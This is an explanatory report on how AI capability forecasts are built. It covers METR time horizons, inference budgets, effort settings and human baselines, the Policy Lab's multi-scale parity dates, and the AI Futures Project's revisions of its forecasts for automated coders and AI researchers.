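The same study tested whether METR's own software was holding models back. METR's simplest program, ReAct, lets the model take an action, see the result and repeat. Another, Triframe, generates several actions at each step and carries out the one that other copies of the model rate highest. METR compared these with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had developed for their own models. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code than with ReAct in 50.7% of samples,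 and GPT-5 did better with Codex than with Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. A version of GPT-5 trained for Codex might have done better, but METR's researcher doubted that it would more than double the horizon. A doubling would equal only 3.6 months of progress at the November rate.

The effect of a larger budget also depends on the type of work. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that larger budgets helped on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, but brought no meaningful improvement on a defensive benchmark in which agents investigate security incidents. It measured budgets in both dollars and tokens. A hacking agent can test whether its attack worked and try again, while an agent investigating an incident may get no feedback on whether its findings are right.

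*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten leading models on a broader mix of tasks. Longer attempts eventually stopped helping, and parallel attempts helped less than they could have because models often failed to choose the right answer from several candidates. In *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), agents kept improving on four benchmarks as their budget grew from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, but the gain from each tenfold increase eventually shrank. Beyond that point, starting a fresh attempt was a better use of tokens than continuing the old one.

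Evaluators can look for the point where extra spending becomes wasteful. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, divides the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. On difficult tasks, this cost per success first falls as the budget grows, because more attempts succeed, then rises as money goes to attempts that have already gone wrong.

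### The best setting or every setting

Many models offer several effort settings, and higher ones usually spend more tokens on reasoning. Epoch AI used to score each setting separately on the ECI. An older table lists GPT-5 mini at medium effort with a score of 142 and GPT-5 nano at high effort with a score of 139. Aigazine reports that Epoch AI had switched to one score per model by early 2026. For each benchmark, Epoch AI now takes the model's highest score across effort settings and hosting companies. It combines results only for models with the same name and release day, so later versions of GPT-4o remain separate.

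A score that combines a model's best results across settings can be higher than the score of any single setting. Suppose a model scores 90% in mathematics and 50% on computer tasks at high effort, and 80% and 60% at low effort. Either setting averages 70%, but the best results average 75%. The combined score is a reasonable measure of what the model can do if users choose the right setting for each task. Scoring each setting in a separate row is better for forecasting what AI will do at a given price or speed, although each row is then based on fewer results.

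Taking the highest score also favours lucky results. If four settings are equally good and each score has a typical random error of two percentage points, the highest will be about two percentage points too high on average. For a score near 50%, that equals 0.4 ECI points on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope and one ECI point on a benchmark with WeirdML's. At 14 ECI points a year, this is between ten days and four weeks of progress. Newer models benefit more because GPT-4 had no effort settings, but the effect is too small to explain much of the ECI's rise.

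Developers may also publish only their best scores. Epoch AI's own tests and the independent leaderboards it uses reduce this bias, because their results appear even when the scores are low.

Counting the best of several attempts can change a score much more than choosing the best setting. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens, and counted a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. The average score rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 67% to 70% on SWE-Bench Pro. If the exam's slope lies between those of ARC-AGI and WeirdML, the increase would correspond to an ECI four to ten points higher, or three to eight months of progress. Somebody would still have to find the correct answer among the ten, which is easy when a computer can check the answers but hard when only an expert can. METR instead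 counts every attempt, so its horizons describe typical performance.

### Training towards the test

Companies can also raise a score by training a model on the kind of task in the test. *How to game the METR plot* argues that this was easy with METR's original suite because a public paper described each task. Most of the tasks in the range that mattered in 2025 were cybersecurity contests and machine-learning problems. A company could produce similar exercises itself or buy them from a contractor. It might also train on such tasks without METR in mind, since these skills have commercial value and OpenAI has openly targeted them in its Codex models.

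A company's caution could lower a score in the same way. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed six tasks in the two-to-four-hour range. Most of them were cybersecurity contests, and the blogger suspects that Anthropic had avoided training the model in skills that could help attackers.

Solving another 6% of METR's suite roughly doubles a system's horizon, so training for a few tasks can move a forecast date. If every task counted equally, 6% would be about 14 of the 228 tasks. Targeted training that let a model solve that many more would make the date 3.6 months earlier at the November rate, even if the model had not improved at anything else. A single effort of this kind would raise the measured horizon, while efforts that increased every year would also make it grow faster.

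METR adjusts its software on a small development set and measures horizons on a larger, separate set. Most of the tasks are private, which makes it hard for a model to memorise their solutions, but a company can still train on similar tasks. A model trained on thousands of public hacking contests will probably do better on METR's private contests too. It will have improved at hacking contests, but not necessarily as much at other work.

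Varied tests protect better against that mistake because each type of task has less influence. The similar growth that METR found in other fields and the breadth of the ECI make it unlikely that training for a few task types produced the whole trend. Both are weaker evidence about the trend's exact pace, since companies may train for many popular benchmarks at once, which Epoch AI accepts can inflate some models' scores. A lead author of METR's original paper agreed that the number and range of tasks were among the method's main limitations. In January 2026, METR (2026) published that researcher's warning that many people overstate the precision of METR's time horizons.

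### Giving people and AI the same resources

A human baseline is hard to interpret if the people had far more time or money than the AI systems. In PaperBench, a test of reproducing machine-learning research, people scored about twice as high as the best agent but had four times as long. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, joelbkr also gives the example of WeirdML, where a person would need a few hours per task and cost hundreds of dollars, while an agent spends a few dollars at most. A fairer test would let the agent work until it stopped improving or had cost more than a person.

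Even AISI's larger budgets were small by that standard. Its cybersecurity attempts with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average, enough to pay a specialist for four minutes at $150 an hour, and none cost more than $60.

Money is usually a better basis than time for comparing AI agents with people. Agents are usually faster and can work in parallel, but a company deciding whether to use them also has to pay for computing and experiments. METR's July review recommends including all such costs. It also suggests telling people and agents their budget and how they will be scored, because someone with a week to work would plan differently from someone with a day.

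In another July study, METR (2026) tried to compare humans and AI agents at equal cost on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Two regular contributors gave answers implying that each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of work. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. METR then had agents start from the contest's March 2026 record and plotted their progress against spending, including the cost of experiments.

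METR defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and a person would make equal progress. After more than $10,000 of spending, the estimates ranged from zero to about $3,000. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were random variation in training times and disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real gains, and were better value than people at small budgets but worse at large ones. At $2,500 per 1% improvement, a $3,000 horizon corresponds to an improvement of only 1.2%.

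The result is approximate because the human cost estimate comes largely from two interviews, METR's software probably wasted money on experiments, and the companies have not disclosed whether they trained their models on this contest. But it shows why a parity date needs to specify a budget as well as a human baseline. On this problem, the best agents tested had already reached parity for jobs costing a few hundred dollars, while people were still the better choice for a $10,000 project.

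## Placing human performance on the same scale

To estimate from an index's trend when AI will match humans, forecasters need a human score on the same scale, so they look for people who have taken the same benchmarks. Human results are scarce, and the groups tested and the testing conditions vary widely.

### How researchers test people

*AwarenessBench* (2026) tested 12 high-school students, 12 PhD students and 12 IT engineers. They had up to five hours and could use calculators but not search engines or AI. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) recruited 195 American adults online to solve school maths problems and grade solutions to them, with a bonus of ten cents for each correct item. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) paid £15 an hour to 424 online fact-checkers, who spent about three minutes on each question. The fact-checkers could use AI tools but not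 rely on them exclusively, so their scores may partly reflect AI's abilities.

A human baseline is imprecise when it comes from a small group. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the average of 12 people has a 95% margin of error of nearly ten points, compared with two points for 195 people. Some baselines used in forecasts come from even fewer people. Three volunteers took VPCT, a set of visual puzzles. The non-specialist score of 40% on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, came from one computer science PhD student.

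Pay also varies widely. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes 90-minute sessions in San Francisco that paid members of the public about $130, plus $5 for each puzzle environment they solved. They had much more reason to keep trying than someone earning ten cents an item.

The human score on a benchmark can depend partly on how its builders select questions. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the history of GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions. Skilled non-experts scored 34%, even with web access and more than half an hour per question, while experts scored 65%. The builders then made a harder version, GPQA Diamond, from questions that experts had answered correctly and most non-experts had got wrong. On those 198 questions, non-experts scored 22%, below the 25% expected from guessing, and experts scored 81%.

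OpenAI later gave the Diamond questions to other PhD-level experts, who scored 70%. If the benchmark's slope lies between those of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, the gap between 70% and 81% equals three to eight months of AI progress at 14 ECI points a year.

Selection can also let in questions that are too hard. The builders of ARC-AGI-2 kept puzzles that at least two people had solved. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* points out that some puzzles will meet this criterion by luck. If only one person in nine can solve a puzzle and nine people try it, two or more will succeed about 26% of the time. ARC-AGI-2 therefore has two human baselines, 60% for the average test-taker and nearly 100% for a panel credited whenever enough members succeed.

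The range of possible human baselines is just as wide on FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a 2025 competition in which eight teams, totaling about 40 strong mathematics students and specialists, had four and a half hours to solve 23 problems. They could use the internet but not AI, and the winning team received $1,000. The average team solved 19% of the problems, and 35% were solved by at least one team. Adjusting for the easier mix of problems in the full benchmark raises these figures to about 30% and 52%.

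With the same range of slopes, moving the baseline from 19% to 52% would delay parity by six to 16 months. The adjusted figures are probably too high, because the same adjustment gives OpenAI's o4-mini 37%, almost twice its actual score on the full benchmark. But the teams might have done better with more time, and none had specialists in all four advanced fields. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), FrontierMath's faulty problems were not corrected until June 2026, after the competition, so some correct human answers may have received no credit.

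### Standards for human baselines

A 2025 review by Kevin Wei and colleagues found that existing human baselines were not rigorous or well documented enough to support firm comparisons between people and AI. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) list what developers should report when they test AI for dangerous chemical and biological abilities. This includes the number of people tested, their qualifications, how the evaluators recruited and motivated them, how long they had and which tools they could use. Developers should also report the uncertainty in the human score and any differences between the human and AI tests.

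McCaslin and colleagues warn that a human baseline will be artificially low if participants lack time, tools or motivation, which makes AI look more dangerous than it is. In a forecast, the same mistake makes the predicted date of parity too early. Their standard covers only reporting, so a developer could meet it by fully describing a weak baseline.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes comparing AI systems with a representative sample of adults who have completed at least upper secondary school. The adults would have the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI system. For each of ten mental abilities, evaluators would report the share of people the system outperforms. This would produce separate parity dates for the median adult and for someone in the 99th percentile, instead of a single date for "human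 level".

### Five human groups on one scale

The most direct way to put people on a capability index is to treat them as additional test-takers. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, published by the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab in March 2026, did this using Ho and colleagues' scale. The lab collected published human scores, sorted them into groups, and estimated each group's ability as if the group were an AI system. It then fitted a straight line to the abilities of the three most capable AI systems at each date.

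| Human group | Who is in it | Ability | Scores used | Parity date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average humans | Crowd workers and other non-specialists | 0.55 | 2 | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalists | Educated people outside their own field | 1.54 | 4 | February 2024 |
| Domain experts | PhD-level specialists | 2.54 | 3 | May 2025 |
| Committees of domain experts | Combined results of several experts | 2.97 | 2 | About November 2025 |
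| Top performers | The best individual results | 4.53 | 2 | October 2027 |

The lab did not publish a date for committees, so the date in the table is interpolated between the lab's dates for domain experts and top performers. GPT-5, the strongest system in the data, had an ability of 2.81, which is between the levels of domain experts and committees.

The October 2027 date has a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028, but this interval doesn't account for error in the human level. That level comes from two people, the top player on the image benchmark GeoBench and a three-time International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist who took the MATH test. On the lab's trend line, an error of half a unit in their fitted ability would move the date by about seven months.

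A reader objected that AI cannot have passed average humans, generalists and experts when all three are still employable. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab replied that its results concern well-defined technical questions, on which real experts working under time limits did worse than leading models. It had already warned that matching experts on such tests does not mean replacing them at work, where tasks are ambiguous and take much longer.

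### Why people and AI do not fit on one scale

To get the order in the table, the lab removed eight of the 38 benchmarks: ARC-AGI, VPCT, SimpleBench, HellaSwag, PIQA, WinoGrande, OpenBookQA and TriviaQA. These are easy for people but were long hard for AI systems. With them included, average humans ranked above both skilled generalists and domain experts.

Part of the problem is that average humans had mostly taken common-sense tests, while skilled generalists had mostly taken hard science tests. The lab filled some of the gaps by assuming that generalists and experts would score 100% wherever average humans scored above 90%. This moved most of the expert groups back above average humans, but average humans still ranked too high. The lab thinks the remaining error probably comes from missing scores for average humans on hard benchmarks.

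Better data would not make human and AI scores fit on a single scale. On such a scale, a test-taker with greater ability should have a higher expected score on every benchmark. Crowd workers scored 34.5% on MMLU and GPT-4 scored 86.4%, which places people below GPT-4 and therefore below GPT-5. But the average person scored 60% on ARC-AGI-2, where GPT-5 scored at most 18%, which places people above GPT-5. No choice of benchmark difficulties and slopes can fit both results.

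Removing the puzzles avoids this contradiction by narrowing what the scale measures. The December 2022 date therefore marks parity only on technical and scientific questions, and only with the kind of people who do crowd work.

### The four-scale model

At the end of August 2026, the Policy Lab published a model that gives every test-taker four abilities and restores the excluded benchmarks. It covers nine human groups: the five in the table, committees of average humans and of skilled generalists, and two groups of high-school students. Its formula for expected scores is:

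expected score = g + (1 − g) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

Here g is the score from guessing, each θ is one of the test-taker's abilities, each a is how much the benchmark draws on that ability, and d is the benchmark's difficulty. The model can now represent a person who is strong on puzzles but weak on science, or an AI system with the opposite profile. It adds the abilities together, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another, as in an arithmetic mean. The lab also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its skills at once, but the fitting program did not reach a stable solution.

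The lab named each scale after the benchmarks that depend on it most:

- Fluid intelligence covers abstract puzzles, mainly ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 and VPCT.
- Scientific knowledge and reasoning covers GPQA, FrontierMath and tests of knowledge related to biological and chemical weapons.
- Agentic capabilities covers long tasks, including software changes and freelance projects.
- Legacy QA covers older question-answering tests.

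The lab made no forecasts for the last scale, because nobody has run the tests that best define it on recent frontier models.

Four abilities are hard to estimate from so little data. Only 6% of test-taker and benchmark pairs have a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores. When the lab fitted the model several times without further assumptions, the runs converged on two different sets of scales.

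The lab then added two assumptions. It required domain experts to be at least as good as skilled generalists on every scale, and committees to be at least as good as their members. It also assumed that each new release in a family, such as Anthropic's Opus models, would improve on the last, with larger gains after longer gaps, but allowed exceptions where the data pointed the other way. The human ordering alone did not produce a stable set of four scales, but the two assumptions together did. With three scales, different runs still gave different results.

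The four scales describe the data much better than one. The lab tested how well each model predicted individual scores from the rest of the data, using a measure based on the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true score. The final model beat a one-scale model of all the benchmarks by about 1,000 points and the four-scale model without the assumptions by about 107, so roughly nine-tenths of the improvement came from adding scales. The assumptions matter mainly for deciding what the scales mean and where people belong on them.

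### Parity dates as of September 2026

The lab made its forecasts by taking the record-setting systems on each scale and assuming that the rate of improvement over a recent 18-month period would continue.

AI had already passed every human group on scientific knowledge, with a probability between 85% and 95%. The best system scored 94.6% on GPQA Diamond, where domain experts scored 81.2%, and 80.9% on a chemistry test where experts scored 43.3%. The lab cautions that these tests reward broad recall across a field more than research ability. The statistical model even places every AI system since 2023 above the human groups, which is hard to reconcile with GPT-4's score of 39% on GPQA Diamond when the benchmark came out, about half the experts' score. Either the statistical model attributes the experts' advantage to another ability, or it fits such scores badly.

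On agentic tasks, the best systems were just reaching the level of skilled generalists, and the lab projected that they would surpass committees of domain experts by mid-2027. The human side of this comparison is weak because the lab's data include no human scores for the three benchmarks that best define the scale. The committees have only three scores, one from the FrontierMath competition and two that measure how often finance or legal experts agreed with each other.

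On abstract puzzles, AI had probably passed average humans and was close to skilled generalists. It was projected to pass domain experts in spring 2027 and top performers in mid-2028. Neither of these last two groups has a score on ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 or VPCT. The lab's ordering assumption places experts at or above the level of skilled generalists, who scored 98% on ARC-AGI. The spring 2027 date therefore depends heavily on an assumption about how well domain experts, such as chemists and biologists, would do on these puzzles.

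In March 2026, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* described the first two ARC-AGI benchmarks as effectively saturated, largely because of software built around the models. When ARC-AGI-3 launched that month, every frontier model scored below 1% on its environments, which its builders had designed for untrained people to solve. A scale based on the new benchmark would have shown a much larger human lead at the time.

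The 95% intervals for the dates extend several years further than the 50% and 80% intervals, and they are widest for agentic tasks. In the lab's main solution, all the 95% intervals end by 2035. The lab found that its model's predictions of individual scores were more cautious than the data required. It thinks better human baselines would narrow the date intervals the most.

### The second solution

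The dates above come from six of the lab's ten runs. The other four produced the same four scales but placed the human groups differently on them. On average, the human groups were 2.71 units lower on agentic tasks, 0.71 higher on abstract puzzles, and almost unchanged on science. Eighteen older or smaller AI systems also moved on the agentic scale, but the frontier systems did not.

In this second solution, AI is about to pass every human group on agentic tasks but has not yet matched even average humans on puzzles. The dates differ from the main solution's by a few months to several years. The 95% intervals stay fairly narrow for puzzles but become extremely wide for agentic tasks.

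Both solutions fit the scores equally well. The number of runs that reach each solution depends partly on where the runs start, so the six-to-four split does not mean that the main solution has a 60% chance of being right. Forecasters should treat both sets of dates as possible until someone tests more people. The most useful new results would be experts' scores on puzzles and any group's scores on the main agentic benchmarks.

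### The world population and schoolchildren

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, propose comparing AI with the whole world population. They define a question's level as −log_B(p), where p is the share of that population that would answer it correctly. If B is 10, a question that one person in 100 can answer is at level 2.

Nobody has tested a representative sample of the world's population, so the researchers asked language models to estimate p from the results of smaller groups. To check the method, they had the models predict a full sample's results from those of a subgroup, such as its younger members. For ICAR, a set of public reasoning tests, the predictions were off by three to four percentage points on average, and for TIMSS, an international school test of maths and science, they were off by 12 to 16. The TIMSS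 predictions had a correlation of 0.5 to 0.7 with the true results, while the subgroups' unadjusted scores had a correlation of about 0.83. On that measure the adjustment made the estimates worse, and going from one sample to the whole world is a much larger step than going from a subgroup to its full sample.

The Policy Lab's *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* considers this extrapolation too fragile and instead uses the 13- and 14-year-old TIMSS students as its human baseline. It defines a hypothetical good student who correctly answers every question that at least 20% of real students got right and fails the rest. AI surpassed this student between mid-2023 and mid-2024 in all seven groups of abilities that could be compared.

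On the lab's single scale, AI passed average adults in December 2022, at least six months before it passed this 13-year-old. The difference in tests and methods probably explains the odd order. Real students in the top fifth sometimes miss questions that a fifth of their classmates can answer, so the invented student is probably stronger than they are. The adult baseline depends heavily on crowd workers who did only slightly better than guessing on MMLU.

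### How far each choice moves the date

The choice of human group makes the largest difference to the forecast. On the single scale, AI reaches parity with top performers 58 months after it reaches parity with average humans, and parity with domain experts falls exactly halfway between.

Moving from one scale to four can shift the date in either direction, depending on the kind of work.

| Human group | Date on one scale | Date in the four-scale model | Difference |
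|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled generalists | February 2024 | September 2026 (agentic tasks) | 31 months later |
| Domain experts | May 2025 | 2023 or earlier (science) | At least 17 months earlier |
| Domain experts | May 2025 | Spring 2027 (puzzles) | About two years later |
| Committees of domain experts | November 2025 | Mid-2027 (agentic tasks) | About a year and a half later |
| Top performers | October 2027 | Mid-2028 (puzzles) | About eight months later |

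The number of scales does not account for all of these differences. Between March and August the lab also added benchmarks, newer AI systems and more human scores, and changed how it extended the trend. It reclassified the mathematics medallist from top performer to domain expert, and reassigned an estimated MMLU score of about 90% from domain experts to the best high-school students.

Restoring the eight excluded benchmarks to the single scale reverses the order of the dates, so that AI reaches the level of domain experts before that of average humans. This effect is harder to express in months, because restoring the benchmarks changes every estimate of ability and difficulty. If the date for experts stayed at May 2025, the date for average humans would become more than 29 months later.

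## Forecasting models that take an index as input

Extending a trend line to find a parity date assumes that the pace of progress will stay constant. Forecasting models allow for changes in pace, for example if growth in computing slows or AI speeds up its own development. They also usually predict when AI will reach a practical milestone, such as being able to take over all of a company's programming, rather than when it will match a human test score.

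The most detailed public examples come from the AI Futures Project, a research group that published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. Its forecasters have revised their dates several times and explained which inputs led to the changes.

### From a time horizon to a milestone

The 2025 model started from METR's 80% time horizon, which the forecasters set at 15 minutes, and a doubling time of 4.5 months. They then chose the horizon at which AI would count as a "superhuman coder", roughly an AI that matches a company's best programmers and works 30 times as fast. Nikola Jurkovic chose one and a half months, while Eli Lifland chose ten years, partly to allow for the gap between METR's tasks and real work. Finally, the forecasters shortened the projected time to reach that horizon because they expected AI to speed up AI research along the way.

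The forecasters gave roughly equal weight to two curves. On the first, every doubling took 4.5 months. On the second, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, so the horizon grew faster than exponentially. The wait on the second curve is:

wait = T × (1 − (1 − a)^n) ÷ a

Here T is the first doubling time, a is the fraction by which each doubling time is shorter than the last (0.1), and n is the number of doublings needed. The table applies both curves to the two required horizons. It counts a year as 2,000 working hours and leaves out any speed-up from AI research.

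| Required 80% horizon | Doublings | Wait with constant doublings | Wait with each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (250 hours) | 10.0 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years (20,000 hours) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| Unlimited | No finite number | Never | 45 months |

With constant doublings, the disagreement between Jurkovic and Lifland is worth 28 months. On the faster curve it is worth less than eight.

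### The dispute over faster-than-exponential growth

The strongest criticism concerns the last row of the table. In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, titotal, a blogger and computational physicist, shows that this curve reaches infinity after T ÷ a months, whatever the starting point or target. titotal points out that it could start at a nanosecond and still pass a trillion years before the end of 2029. When a Reddit user cut the starting horizon in the project's simulation to 15 nanoseconds, the most common arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median was 2035. The 10% figure therefore determined much of the forecast that appeared to depend on the measured horizon, and the original model included no uncertainty about that figure.

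Lifland and his colleagues had two main reasons for the curve. First, going from one-month to two-month tasks seems to require fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks. Second, AI should eventually beat people at tasks of any length, which could never happen if the horizon only grew exponentially. titotal doubts the first reason because AI learns from examples, and there are far more tutorials and worked examples for short tasks than for year-long ones.

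*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* rejected most of the criticisms but acknowledged a few mistakes. AI Futures Project reported that the main correction would have made its median forecast for a superhuman coder about nine months later. It also dropped the argument that the shrinking delay between training a model and releasing it supported the curve, since titotal had shown that the shrinking delay counted against it.

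Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, defended the second reason again in December 2025. He argued that if AI will one day outperform people at every task length, the horizon must become infinite at some date, whether along a smooth curve or in a sudden break. In a March 2026 essay, Cotra suggests how that might happen. Most projects that take a person a year are bundles of tasks that take a few weeks, so agents that reliably manage 80-hour tasks might be able to handle projects of any size. But Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because splitting a six-month project into pieces that can be done without understanding the wider project could itself take two months.

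These arguments make it likely that the horizon will eventually grow faster than any exponential. They don't show that it has started to, or that 10% is the right figure, and Moss found that METR's data can't determine the shape of the trend. The arguments are also about how ability relates to task length, so a forecaster could accept that the horizon will grow this fast and still expect the underlying abilities to improve at a steady pace.

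### Why the December 2025 model gave later dates

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the first version at the end of December. In the new model, AI that codes better lets a company run experiments faster. The experiments improve its algorithms, which raises effective compute and lengthens the horizon. Limited compute for experiments slows this loop.

The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The next is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which is also as good as the best human researchers at choosing experiments and learning from them, a skill the project calls research taste. The broadest comparison with humans is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

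With Lifland's median settings, the forecast date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 in the old model to December 2031 in the new one. The project divided the five-year delay among four changes.

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less speed-up from AI before the milestone | 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing and staff | 1 year |
| Treating computing for experiments as a limit | 1 year |
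| New parameter values, mainly for the time horizon | 1 year |

Only about 0.6 years of the total came from 80% horizons growing more slowly than the forecasters had expected. The rest came mostly from changes in how they modelled research. The old version had wrongly assumed, for example, that software improvements would not get harder to find, so doubling research speed would permanently double the rate of progress.

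The assumed shape of the growth curve still had a large effect on the forecast. When Kokotajlo changed his settings from faster-than-exponential to exponential growth, the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder moved five years later, to 2034. When he also shortened the doubling time to about four months, the forecast became 2030.

Lifland also adjusted the output by judgement, moving his median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032 to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. Only one row of the table shows a longer delay.

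### How the medians moved

*AI 2027* described a path in which superintelligence arrives in 2027. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), that was the most likely single year, and several news outlets covering the changes compared it with the later model's median. A median is later than the most likely year when a forecast gives some probability to very distant dates.

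The table tracks the two forecasters' medians for Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or for artificial general intelligence where that term is used in the same sense. The April 2026 dates come from applying the project's reported shift of about a year and a half.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
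| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland had both made much larger revisions before they had any such model. Kokotajlo's median forecast fell from about 2070 in 2018 to 2027 by the end of 2022, and Lifland's fell from 2060 in 2021 to 2035 by mid-2024.

The shift in April 2026 was due more to the index. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists METR's new task suite and the results of three new systems among its causes. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the 80% horizon he required for an Automated Coder from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His median for that milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

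Lowering the requirement to one year removes 1.6 doublings, or just over six months at a four-month doubling time. No new measurement showed that one year was enough. The same new system extended the trend and led Kokotajlo to lower the requirement, so one impressive release can affect a forecast twice.

### Replacing the time horizon with coding uplift

By August the forecasters were dissatisfied with the time horizon, because it is unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. They preferred coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* describes a simple model in which uplift minus one grows exponentially. Subtracting one removes the speed engineers would have without AI.

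Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the required uplift at 20. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, from mid-August 2026 to May 2028. Raising the requirement to 32, the median in the project's full model, adds only three and a half months.

Coding uplift makes the target clearer than a time horizon does, but the starting level is much less certain. A METR study measured an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thought these figures were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In April 2026 Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 moves the forecast date almost a year later, while starting from 4 moves it eight months earlier.

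The August model could also use revenue. The forecasters found that each 15-point rise in the ECI had coincided with a tenfold rise in a leading company's yearly revenue, and then guessed how much revenue an Automated Coder would bring in. All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which he found striking. However, he had chosen the inputs for all three himself, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate forecasters would be.

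The update also fixed an error that counted AI's help twice. The earlier code treated the current rate of progress as if people had produced it without AI, then added AI's contribution on top. This would have made the projected dates too early once AI began to help noticeably.

### The November 2026 revision

In early November, METR published an investigation of Anthropic that used an internal capability index called AECI, according to the Chinese news report *前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026). The index rose by about 15 points per year before October 2025 and about 29 points per year afterwards, an estimated 1.9-fold speed-up (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the increase in pace.

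Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7). All of them now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development, and they put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

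They compared several ways of getting from the new evidence to a date.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Existing model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
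| Exponential trend in the uplift staff report | Mid-2028 |

The February date is the earliest and the least secure. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the chance of an acceleration that large by November had been less than 4% in the August model, so the February date comes from a small group of unusual runs in which several inputs favour fast progress. The dates became later when the forecasters also required the runs to match a 1.2-fold acceleration in May.

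METR's estimate of the speed-up also depends on how it built the index. Under other assumptions about how hard the test questions were, the estimate ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold. If AI still accounted for four-fifths of the speed-up, the acceleration due to AI would be between about 1.1-fold and 2.5-fold.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts that Anthropic has sped up but thinks more computing for experiments is a likely cause. He also objects to the forecast's last step. Many people with later dates expect AI to automate AI research first and then stall, for instance because data from other fields are hard to collect. METR's findings concern only AI research, so they give those people no reason to change their minds. This objection applies much more strongly to the forecast for Top-Expert-Dominating AI than to the one for a Superhuman AI Researcher.

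### METR's simpler model

In February 2026 Thomas Kwa, the lead author of METR's original time-horizon paper, built a model with eight parameters instead of the AI Futures Project's 33. His main complaint, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), was that the project's setting for how much easier or harder each doubling becomes could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. He left the time horizon out and modelled the share of AI research that AI can do:

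f = σ(v × (ln(effective compute) − ln(E)))

research output = (staff ÷ (1 − f))^α × compute^ζ

Here f is the share of work that is automated, E is the effective compute at which half the work is automated, and v controls how quickly automation spreads. People do only the remaining work, so automating half the work doubles their effective number. The exponents α and ζ control how much extra staff and extra computing add to research output. That output improves algorithms, which raises effective compute, but each improvement is harder to find than the last, and β sets how much harder.

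Kwa made cautious assumptions: AI never automates all of the work, research taste is not a separate skill, and the formula for f rules out a trend that bends upwards by itself. Even so, the median date for 99% automation is 2032. He concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it.

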